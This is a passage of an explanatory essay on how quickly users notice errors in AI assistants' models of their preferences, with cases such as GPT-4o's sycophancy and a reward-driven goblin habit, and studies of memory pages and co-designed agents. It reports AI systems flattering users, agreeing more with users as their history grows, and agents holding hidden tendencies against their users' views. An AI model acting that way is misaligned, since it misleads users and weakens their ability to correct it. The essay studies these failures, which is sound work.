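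Yet the people who tried the update before its release had apparently liked it. OpenAI released it based on their reactions, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. For the update, OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may enjoy compliments at first but find them grating with repetition, which could explain why early ratings and a few days of use gave opposite results.

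The three days don't show how long a typical user took to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in 10,000 had complained, that would have meant 50,000 complaints while nearly everyone else was content or unaware.

Anthropic took longer to correct a change to Claude Code. It had lowered the default level of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen, in effect guessing that users would accept less thorough work in return for speed. It reversed the change 34 days later, after users said they preferred the opposite. Two more faults appeared in March and April. A bug made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. LeadDev reports that a new instruction on 16 April, which limited the agent to 25 words between actions, made its code worse until Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

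According to InfoQ (2026), users reported very different symptoms because each change reached different users at different times. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) observed that two months of complaints had turned out to be based on real problems. InfoQ also reports that most users left the reasoning level at its new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Some may have preferred the speed, while others may have noticed poor results without connecting them to a setting they could have changed.

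A milder oddity lasted for months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that was meant to favour good answers but also favoured creature metaphors, and the habit spread to other modes. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times as high as in other responses.

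Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI as saying that a single mention of a goblin could be "harmless, even charming". The company and some users noticed a larger rise in mentions after GPT-5.4 came out, about four months after GPT-5.1, and OpenAI then began to trace the cause. By the time it finished, it had already begun training GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts that employees testing the new model immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins, though by then they probably knew what to look for.

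### Faults that took an insider or an audit to find

Facebook demotes posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which draws on a leaked internal report, describes a fault that instead gave such posts up to 30% more views. Engineers noticed the surge when it started in October 2021 but couldn't find the cause. It faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault in March, five months after they first noticed the surge.

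Carpenter (2022) notes in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that the public learned of the problem with Facebook's feed only from The Verge's article at the end of March. A user who saw a false post could not have known that it belonged further down the feed. Clicks would also have been a poor guide to what users wanted. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

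Users may also have had little to notice. The internal report estimated that the fault had exposed up to half of all feed views to potential risks, but a Meta spokesman quoted by TechHQ said it had affected very few views because most posts aren't eligible for demotion.

The UltraFeedback error affected training data rather than a live service. Developers use *UltraFeedback* (2023), a large collection of answers with AI-written scores and critiques, to teach chatbots which answers people are likely to prefer. Argilla found the error when its staff sorted the answers by score and read the ones at the top. Some had a perfect 10 beside a highly negative critique. The company first found hundreds of such cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. The dataset was about two months old when Argilla published its account on 1 December 2023.

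The problem had barely shown in test scores. Zephyr, a chatbot whose developers had trained it on the faulty scores, got 7.34 out of 10 on a standard test of conversation. Argilla trained a similar chatbot on the same answers but with different ratings, which changed the preferred answer in about half the cases. Argilla's chatbot got 7.30. The new ratings were not purely a correction of the old ones, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the error. But a developer who looked only at test scores would have had no reason to read the data.

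### A forgotten instruction

In 2025 Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, told the AI tool that collected his research reading to bring him only peer-reviewed work. This seemed responsible at the time. Then much of the most useful work on AI and education began to appear as white papers from AI companies and as preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The tool kept following the instruction, so for months it left out what he considered the best work in his field. Illingworth (2026) points out in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* that no error message ever appeared, because the tool was doing what he had asked.

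The first signs came from colleagues, who kept emailing him papers that the tool should have found first. For a long time he took the emails as proof that he was well connected. Eventually he thought to read the file where the tool kept its instructions, and he found the line near the top.

The emails were probably strong evidence about the tool, but Illingworth didn't think to treat them that way. Suppose that one in five of the papers colleagues send is new to someone whose tool works, and four in five are new to someone whose tool leaves out preprints. Each unfamiliar paper then multiplies the score in Wald's test by four, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 64, well past the limit of 19. Illingworth took longer to notice because he had another, more pleasant explanation.

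The user could not say exactly how long he took to notice the error. The instruction suited him when he wrote it and became wrong as publishing habits changed, so he knew when he had written it but not when it became wrong.

Illingworth also mentions a question that gets an AI tool to describe its own rules, but says it would not have revealed this line. Reading the stored text did reveal it, and some assistants now have a memory page where users can read what is stored. Checking the text this way becomes harder as it grows. He cites an Anthropic report in which two AI models played the video game Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four. Few people would read 413 files, although the badges measure how well the models played, not how easily a person could find a mistake.

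He sells advice on checking AI tools through his newsletter, so the story serves his interests. The details are still plausible, and they match Glassman's experience when she searched for information on pregnancy. She discovered what an answer had left out only when another source contradicted it.

### Do shared errors and additions surface sooner?

Judging from the table, errors that many people share probably surface sooner than errors in one person's preference model, because only one of the people affected has to speak up. Unwanted additions probably surface sooner than omissions, because they appear on the screen. But Illingworth's case is the only personal error in the table and also the only omission, so it can't show which factor mattered more.

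Users may not notice an error even when it affects many of them. The GPT-4o update and the Facebook fault both showed unwanted material to huge numbers of people. ChatGPT's users complained within days, but on Facebook engineers noticed the surge. ChatGPT's users could recognize the flattery because it came in reply to their own messages, and they knew whether their ideas deserved the praise. Facebook's users had no correct ranking to compare with the one they saw.

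A large number of users also produces many false alarms, like those from people in the X experiment whose feeds had not changed. The main benefit of a shared error is that users can compare their experiences. A programmer who suspects that Claude Code has got worse can look for others who think so too. Illingworth could not do this, because nobody else was using the same instruction.

The Claude Code bug tests the second pattern because it began as an omission. The agent lost its earlier reasoning, and users noticed because it then repeated itself. So users can notice an omission fairly quickly if it spoils something they do see. Illingworth's missing papers, by contrast, didn't affect the ones that arrived. The goblins show that, conversely, an addition can go on for months if each instance is harmless.

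A better predictor may be whether the error produces something a user can recognize as wrong without help. Seven cases can't establish this, especially since the table includes only cases where somebody recorded the dates.

### The errors missing from the table

The table includes only errors that were noticed and made public. It therefore leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, which have the longest delays.

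The resulting bias can be very large. Suppose half of all errors take a month to notice on average, and the other half take ten years. A researcher who studies errors that began a year ago will find nearly all of the first group but only about 10% of the second. The errors the researcher finds will have taken about six weeks to notice on average, although the true average is about five years.

The record also includes only errors that became public. Facebook's users learned of the ranking fault from a leak. Sahar Massachi, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that faults in such a large system are inevitable, then asked, "How would we even know?" Errors in an assistant's model of one person are even less likely to become public, because most people who find an outdated line in its memory will presumably delete it and tell nobody. But published personal accounts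 may overstate the delay among errors that people do find, because a rule that someone forgot for months makes a better story than one they corrected the next morning.

### High ratings for conversations that people may regret

Ratings avoid part of this problem, because satisfied users leave them too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that might leave people with false beliefs or value judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call all of these disempowerment. Disempowerment overlaps only partly with preference misspecification, since an assistant that tells people what they hope to hear may have judged their wishes correctly. The overlap is clearest when a user sends a personal message that an assistant drafted, then feels that it didn't express what they wanted to say.

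Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in roughly 270 conversations, or 0.018% of the total.

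Some people recognized the problem soon after acting. In one group of about 50 conversations, Claude had drafted or coached messages that users then sent to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many came back to say they regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Often the message had already led to a quarrel or a rejection. In another group of about 50, users had come to believe in conspiracies or other distorted versions of reality. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most of them still held the belief.

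The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values.

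This is consistent with people marking a conversation down only once they notice the harm. However, the low ratings are partly due to the method, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users, and each rating covers the whole conversation, so it can't show whether the user would have preferred a different answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

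The researchers also saw only one conversation at a time. Someone who realized a month later that a message had been a mistake, and never told Claude, would look like a satisfied user. They therefore treat their counts of actual harm as a probable minimum.

A developer's own tools may not reveal the problem either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model, the kind of scoring model that Wu tested, to pick the best answers. The picked answers were disempowering about as often as the full set.

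### Agreement that grows with a user's history

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering for everyone at once. An assistant can also become more agreeable towards one person as it learns about them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for about two weeks, each asking 90 of their ordinary questions on average.

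The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, in all of which the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The models answered without any history, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows how often an answer failed to suggest that the person had done anything wrong, and by how many percentage points this changed when the model had the student's history:

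| Model | No history | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A short profile had a larger effect than the full conversations on three of the models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Knowledge of the user can't explain the whole effect, because unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9. Jain told Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than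 its content.

The models wrote this advice after the two weeks were over, and the students never rated it. Another model judged it instead, agreeing with the majority of human checkers 81.5% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that history can make an assistant more agreeable, but it doesn't show whether users notice.

The students compared two explanations of each of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes. The model wrote one using the student's history and one without it, and the students rated how closely each matched their views. About half the time they gave both the same rating. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had guessed those views correctly, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A user who saw only one version would find a shift that small hard to notice. The shift would also have no release date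 and would differ between users, so a wave of complaints like the one in April 2025 seems much less likely.

### What people think an assistant remembers

To blame a bad answer on a stored preference, a user has to know that the assistant stores preferences. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users of AI assistants, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought memory worked. Their answers fell into four groups:

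- Memory lasts only as long as the current chat.
- The company adds people's conversations to the data on which it trains the model.
- The assistant summarizes what people say and keeps selected points. This is the closest to how ChatGPT's saved memories work.
- They didn't know. One person was unsure whether a memory function existed, and another, who worked on AI research, had never used it.

Eighteen interviews can't show how common each belief is. Some participants were also using older assistants, and the first belief is correct for any product without a lasting memory.

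These beliefs affect where people look for an error. Someone who thinks their words have permanently become part of the model has little reason to look for a saved entry to delete. Users who thought that memory ended with the chat sometimes opened a new chat to clear a flawed instruction. If the assistant had saved the instruction, the mistake would reappear there, and they might reasonably conclude that nothing they had said was causing it.

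## Trials of showing users the preference model

So far, users have mostly had to infer the preference model from the agent's choices. A user who could read the model might find a false entry before it led to a bad choice. No study seems to have measured how much sooner people notice errors this way, but several trials show which errors people catch in a readable model and which they approve.

A short calculation shows what a readable page could achieve. Suppose a user reads the page every T months, and has a chance p of spotting a wrong entry at each reading. If entries go wrong at random times, the average delay is

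T · [1/2 + (1−p)/p] months.

The first term is the average wait until the next reading, and the second accounts for readings at which the user overlooks the error. In the tablet experiments on political opinions, people corrected about half of the altered answers, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for p. A user who reads the page every month would take six weeks on average to notice the error, and one who reads it once a year would take 18 months. These figures assume that the error appears on the page. They also assume, optimistically, that someone who overlooked a line once is no more likely to overlook it again.

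### What the memory pages show in late 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have a page where users can read and change what the assistant has stored about them. Gemini's is the newest. In March 2026 Google was still telling users to delete every chat containing a detail they wanted Gemini to forget. In November it introduced its page, Memory summary. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but also found it working on a free account elsewhere.

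| Assistant | What the user can read | How to change it | What the page may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary of the main points, with sources listed under some replies | Type a correction, or select "Don't mention this again" | Details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources not shown individually |
| Claude | A list of short files, one for each topic | Edit or delete a file, or tell Claude in a chat | Old chats, which Claude can search separately |
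| Gemini | A summary in categories such as work and interests, with a history of changes | Edit the text, or type a request | Material in connected apps that Gemini consults while answering |

Claude's page comes closest to a complete list. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which a user can correct in one file for all later conversations. However, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can also search past chats on paid plans, so a reply may draw on something that is in none of the files, although it will then cite the old chat.

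Claude doesn't store information about sensitive topics, such as health or religion, unless the user allows it. If the user does, a notice appears each time Claude saves such information, so the user can object within seconds without having to remember to open a settings page. Adding notices for ordinary topics would catch more errors but interrupt people far more often.

ChatGPT's summary is harder to check because the system keeps revising it. The memory used to work like a list of notes, mostly of things people had told it, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the old list a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the change disruptive. People can quickly see whether an entry they wrote is still there, but they have to reread a rewritten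 paragraph each time. However, OpenAI found that saved memories tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time.

An error can persist after a user has found it and tried to correct it. OpenAI explains that "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a detail but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. In Claude, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it. A user who deletes only the chat and assumes the memory is gone may see the same mistake weeks later and look for another cause.

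In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (2026), the technology journalist Megan Ellis tested correcting Gemini's summary of its user. Ellis had mentioned owning two cats in a conversation in Afrikaans, and the summary included this fact in English. After Ellis typed a request to remove it, Gemini's answers no longer gave the number of cats, but they did mention a change to the summary about cats. Ellis also found that Gemini answers inconsistently when asked in a chat what it remembers, so the summary page is the better place to check.

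It is unclear how often people open these pages. In the Twitter experiment described earlier, 32% of people used a working slider beside their feed. Gemini's page is three menus deep, so the share of people who use it could well be lower. During its gradual rollout, Google could give the page to a random half of eligible users and compare how soon people in each half first corrected something.

### Readable profiles for feeds

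A feed represents a user's tastes as learned weights, which nobody can read. In 2022 Filip Radlinski and co-authors argued that recommenders could instead describe those tastes in ordinary language that the user could read and change. AI-written descriptions worked well in the lottery experiment, but 13 choices between lotteries are much easier to summarize than years of listening to music.

The system also has to use the description it shows. If a feed ranks posts by learned weights and writes the description afterwards, editing the description won't change the feed, and users may not notice, as with the fake slider. One way to check would be to add an unlikely interest, such as brass bands, and see whether related posts appear.

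### Tracing an inference to its source

A line such as "interested in acting" is hard to judge without knowing where it came from. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool called the Reflective Layer to supply this information. It works on a user's exported ChatGPT history:

1. The tool extracts facts from the user's messages. In the researchers' example, the user asked for help with a sick-leave note, woke up with a fever again, and offered to send some work to a client that night. Each fact keeps a link to its message.
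2. It combines related facts into inferences that go beyond them, each with a confidence score. Here it inferred, with 78% confidence, that the user may feel under pressure to work while sick.
3. It estimates how sensitive each inference is.
4. It displays the inferences in a graph, where the user can follow each one back to the messages behind it.

The 18 participants explored the inferences made about them for about 15 minutes and then rated 12 each (one person had only 11). Each person picked six that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and were neutral about another 7%.

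People considered the remaining 34 inferences inaccurate. Several came from messages the tool had taken out of context. One person had pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting. A third wanted to reply "I only asked you one time" when the tool treated a single request as a habit.

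People used the links to tell whether the tool had misread a real message or made up an inference, and to decide what to correct. Without the links, users have to guess from a bad choice what the model has wrong. One participant had looked through old chat logs before and had not noticed many of the patterns the tool showed. A list of conclusions may therefore reveal more than the raw history, even though the history contains all the evidence.

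People wanted to correct or withdraw inaccurate inferences and to limit who could use accurate ones that they considered private. They also wanted inferences that were useful for only one task to expire when the task was over.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the 34 inaccurate inferences, which suggests that the other 12 didn't bother them much. A user at home might leave entries like those alone, although they could still lead to a bad booking. A deletion also doesn't always mean that the entry was wrong. Participants rated 23 inferences as accurate but not useful for the system to know, so a company that counted deletions as errors would overcount errors.

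The inferences came from the researchers' own tool, and people rated a selection weighted towards striking and sensitive ones, so the 77% doesn't measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's memory. Most participants used such assistants daily and were highly familiar with AI. Each participant attended one 90-minute session, so the study shows that people can recognize errors soon after seeing them, but not how long the same errors would have lasted otherwise.

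### Agents that people helped to write

If reading a model helps, helping to write it might seem better still. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, gives the main reason for doubt. Twelve people in the UK helped to build agents that would represent them in decisions about home energy, such as when to charge an electric car:

1. Each person completed a survey about their values, personality, home and household.
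2. GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of the person.
3. In an interview planned to last an hour, the person corrected the description and added to it.
4. The person answered three energy scenarios and then saw the agent's answers. If the two differed too much, the system rewrote the description using the person's comments, and the agent tried again.
5. Later, the person answered a survey with new scenarios. Fell had the agent answer the same ones separately.

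In the final survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Yet the agents' answers to the new scenarios ranged from full agreement with their participant to almost none. Participants never saw these answers, so they based their opinion of the agent on the interview.

People caught errors while reading and testing. They often toned down flattering lines. One person said the description called them environmentally responsible, but "whether I really am is another matter". When agents assumed that anyone who valued fairness would support cheaper energy for poorer households, people who disagreed said so.

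Users had less chance of catching what the description left out. A user can approve every line of a profile and still have an agent that lacks an important fact. The interviews didn't cover electric cars, for example, so the agents had no information about how their users used them. When a new scenario proposed slower charging at times of low renewable generation, the agents' answers focused on the benefits to the grid, while people who opposed it worried about needing the car urgently. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides on this proposal, the agent was the one in favor.

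Fell suggests several reasons why people trusted their agents so much. The first is that the testing was short and usually ended well. An agent that disagrees with its user 26% of the time would still match them on three scenarios in a row about 40% of the time. In the interviews, an agent that failed could also retry the same scenario after the system had added the person's objections to its description, so passing the second time was weak evidence that it could predict the person's views on other scenarios. One agent learned in this way to oppose cheaper tariffs for poorer households, then opposed a new proposal on which its person was neutral.

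Another possible cause is the Barnum effect, in which people accept a general statement, such as a horoscope, as a good description of themselves because it is presented as personal. The agents did best on questions where most people gave the same answer, so knowledge of the individual may have contributed little. Each person saw only their own agent, so they could not tell that it sounded much like everyone else's.

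People may also have wanted their agents to do well. Fell cites the "IKEA effect", the tendency to value something more after helping to make it, and notes that participants seemed excited by matches and disappointed by mismatches. Some may have liked an agent that sounded more considerate than they did. One participant supported a tariff that varied by time of day because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to shift their energy use. The participant had given a different answer but felt that the agent had captured "everything that I would want".

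In that case the person's view moved towards the agent's. Fell argues that agreement can also come from the agent moving towards the person, or from both moving at once, and that people may experience all three as the agent getting them right. This makes the validation survey hard to interpret. Few people have settled views on energy tariffs, and respondents might have answered differently a week later, so some of the mismatches probably came from ordinary wavering.

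Wavering alone would not explain why the disagreements about car charging all went the same way. People sometimes chose neither side of a question, but the agents never did and were more likely to express strong support or opposition. These patterns suggest the agents had tendencies of their own, which no participant could see from one agent's answers.

The study shows that people can be very satisfied with an agent that often disagrees with them. With only twelve participants, it can't show how common its results are, and Fell warns against reading the numbers as measurements. It also had no group that received an agent without helping to write it, so it can't show that taking part made people satisfied.

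### Other ways to check

Reading a profile works best for specific false facts, such as a wrong phone number. Other methods can catch some of what it misses.

Users could look at the options that the agent rejected. This helps when the differences are easy to see, as with prices, but people who compared two plans side by side barely did better than chance at picking the more helpful one. ChatGPT users can run a related check by starting a temporary chat with "Unpersonalized" selected, which switches off memories and custom instructions. If a request for a hotel gets different answers with and without personalization, the user can ask what assumption about them would explain the difference. Answers also vary by chance, so one comparison is weak evidence.

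The agent could instead ask when it is unsure. This takes little effort from the user, but it works only if the agent recognizes that it is unsure. The agents described at the start rarely asked for clarification after a user's preferences had changed. Fell's agents gave firm answers even where their people were torn, so they would probably not have asked either.

Expiry dates can catch outdated preferences that no one suspects are wrong. Suppose each stored preference lapses six months after the user last confirmed it. If preferences change at random times, an outdated one will last three months on average and never more than six, provided the user answers the reminder thoughtfully. An expiry date would also have prompted Illingworth to reconsider the forgotten rule about peer-reviewed papers.

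OpenAI's system already does something similar for events, and can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But a taste for quiet restaurants has no end date, so any date for asking about it would be a guess. The system would also need a rule for unanswered reminders. MovieLens members ignored nearly 99% of the optional questions on their homepage. If unanswered preferences lapse, an assistant may lose the fact that its user is vegetarian, but if they stay, the expiry date has no effect.

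### A blind test with 20 choices

The remaining method compares the agent's choices with the user's own. It needs no knowledge of how the agent works, so it suits a feed's weights as well as an assistant's notes:

1. Someone other than the user, or a simple program, prepares 20 pairs of options of the kind the agent handles, such as flights.
2. The user picks one from each pair and records the choice before seeing what the agent would pick.
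3. The agent picks from the same pairs without seeing the user's choices.
4. The user counts the mismatches. Four or more set off the alarm.

The order matters because people in Fell's study sometimes adopted the agent's answer after seeing it. Seeing the answer can't change a choice that has already been recorded.

In the experiment with faces, people repeated 93% of their choices when there had been no swap, so assume that even a right model mismatches 7% of the time. For a wrong model, assume 26%, since the better of the two agents in the lottery experiment matched 74% of people's choices. If q is the chance of a mismatch on each pair, and the pairs are independent, the chance of an alarm is

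P(4 or more mismatches) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) · qᵏ · (1−q)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 3,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. With q at 0.07, the chances of zero, one, two and three mismatches are 23%, 35%, 25% and 11%. Before rounding they add up to 95.3%, which leaves a false alarm about 5% of the time. With q at 0.26, the same four chances add up to only 20%, so the test catches the agent about 80% of the time.

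A longer test catches more, especially when the model is only mildly wrong:

| Pairs | Mismatches for an alarm | False alarms (7% mismatch) | Caught (26% mismatch) | Caught (13% mismatch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3% | 50% | 13% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 80% | 26% |
| 40 | 6 | 6% | 97% | 42% |

The result depends heavily on how consistent the user is. If a user contradicts themselves 14% of the time, like the MovieLens members, the 20-pair test gives a false alarm 30% of the time. At 32%, the rate for people who compared AI answers based on their own memories, it would give a false alarm about 92% of the time. So users should first answer the same pairs twice, some days apart, and set the alarm threshold based on how often they contradict themselves.

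The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. An agent that knows nothing about the user would pass a test made of easy pairs, such as two flights where one is both cheaper and faster. The pairs should involve trade-offs on which people differ, such as price against a layover, and cover the agent's beliefs that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent misjudges only how its user feels about layovers, and two of the 20 pairs involve one. Even if it gets both wrong, the alarm will go off only about 36% of the time.

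An alarm shows that something is wrong but not what. The mismatched pairs may offer a clue, and this is a good time to read the profile, because the user now knows what kind of error to look for. After correcting the profile, the user needs new pairs for the next test, because reusing the old ones may only show that the agent has learned those answers, as happened in Fell's interviews.

Nobody seems to have tried this test on a personal agent that people use every day. The lottery experiment comes closest, but its participants did not use the comparison to check an agent.

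### The cost in attention

People delegate decisions partly to avoid thinking about them. One of Fell's participants could not make sense of energy tariffs and would have been happy to let AI find the best one. If checking the preference model took longer than making the decisions, delegating them would defeat that purpose.

The table shows guesses at how much time one user would spend. The number of entries comes from the donated ChatGPT memories, which averaged 32 per person among people who had any.

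| Method | Assumed routine | Time per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the profile | 32 entries once a month, 10 seconds each | 1 hour | Doesn't show what the agent lacks |
| Seeing rejected options | Two decisions a week, 1 minute each | 1 hour 45 minutes | Many differences are hard to judge |
| Answering the agent's questions | One a week, 20 seconds each | 20 minutes | A confident agent doesn't ask |
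| Expiry dates | 32 entries twice a year, 10 seconds each | 10 minutes | People may confirm without thinking |
| Blind test | 20 pairs every three months, 30 seconds each | 40 minutes | Covers only the kinds of choice in the test |

Users may need more than ten seconds to check a profile entry. In the Reflective Layer study, people had about 30 minutes to rate 12 inferences, answering nine questions about each. That is two and a half minutes per inference, and at that pace 32 entries would take 80 minutes. A user who only wants to know whether an entry is true can go much faster.

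According to the formula at the start of this section, a blind test every three months would take a little over two months on average to catch an agent that mismatches 26% of the time, and about ten months to catch one that mismatches 13% of the time. A consistent user would get a false alarm about once every five years. Both detection times are shorter than the 50 weeks in the earlier example, but the two calculations rest on different assumptions.

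Forty minutes of testing a year is too much for a music feed. A single test is easier to justify for an agent that chooses insurance, because the user can compare 20 pairs of invented policies in ten minutes before letting the agent buy a real one.
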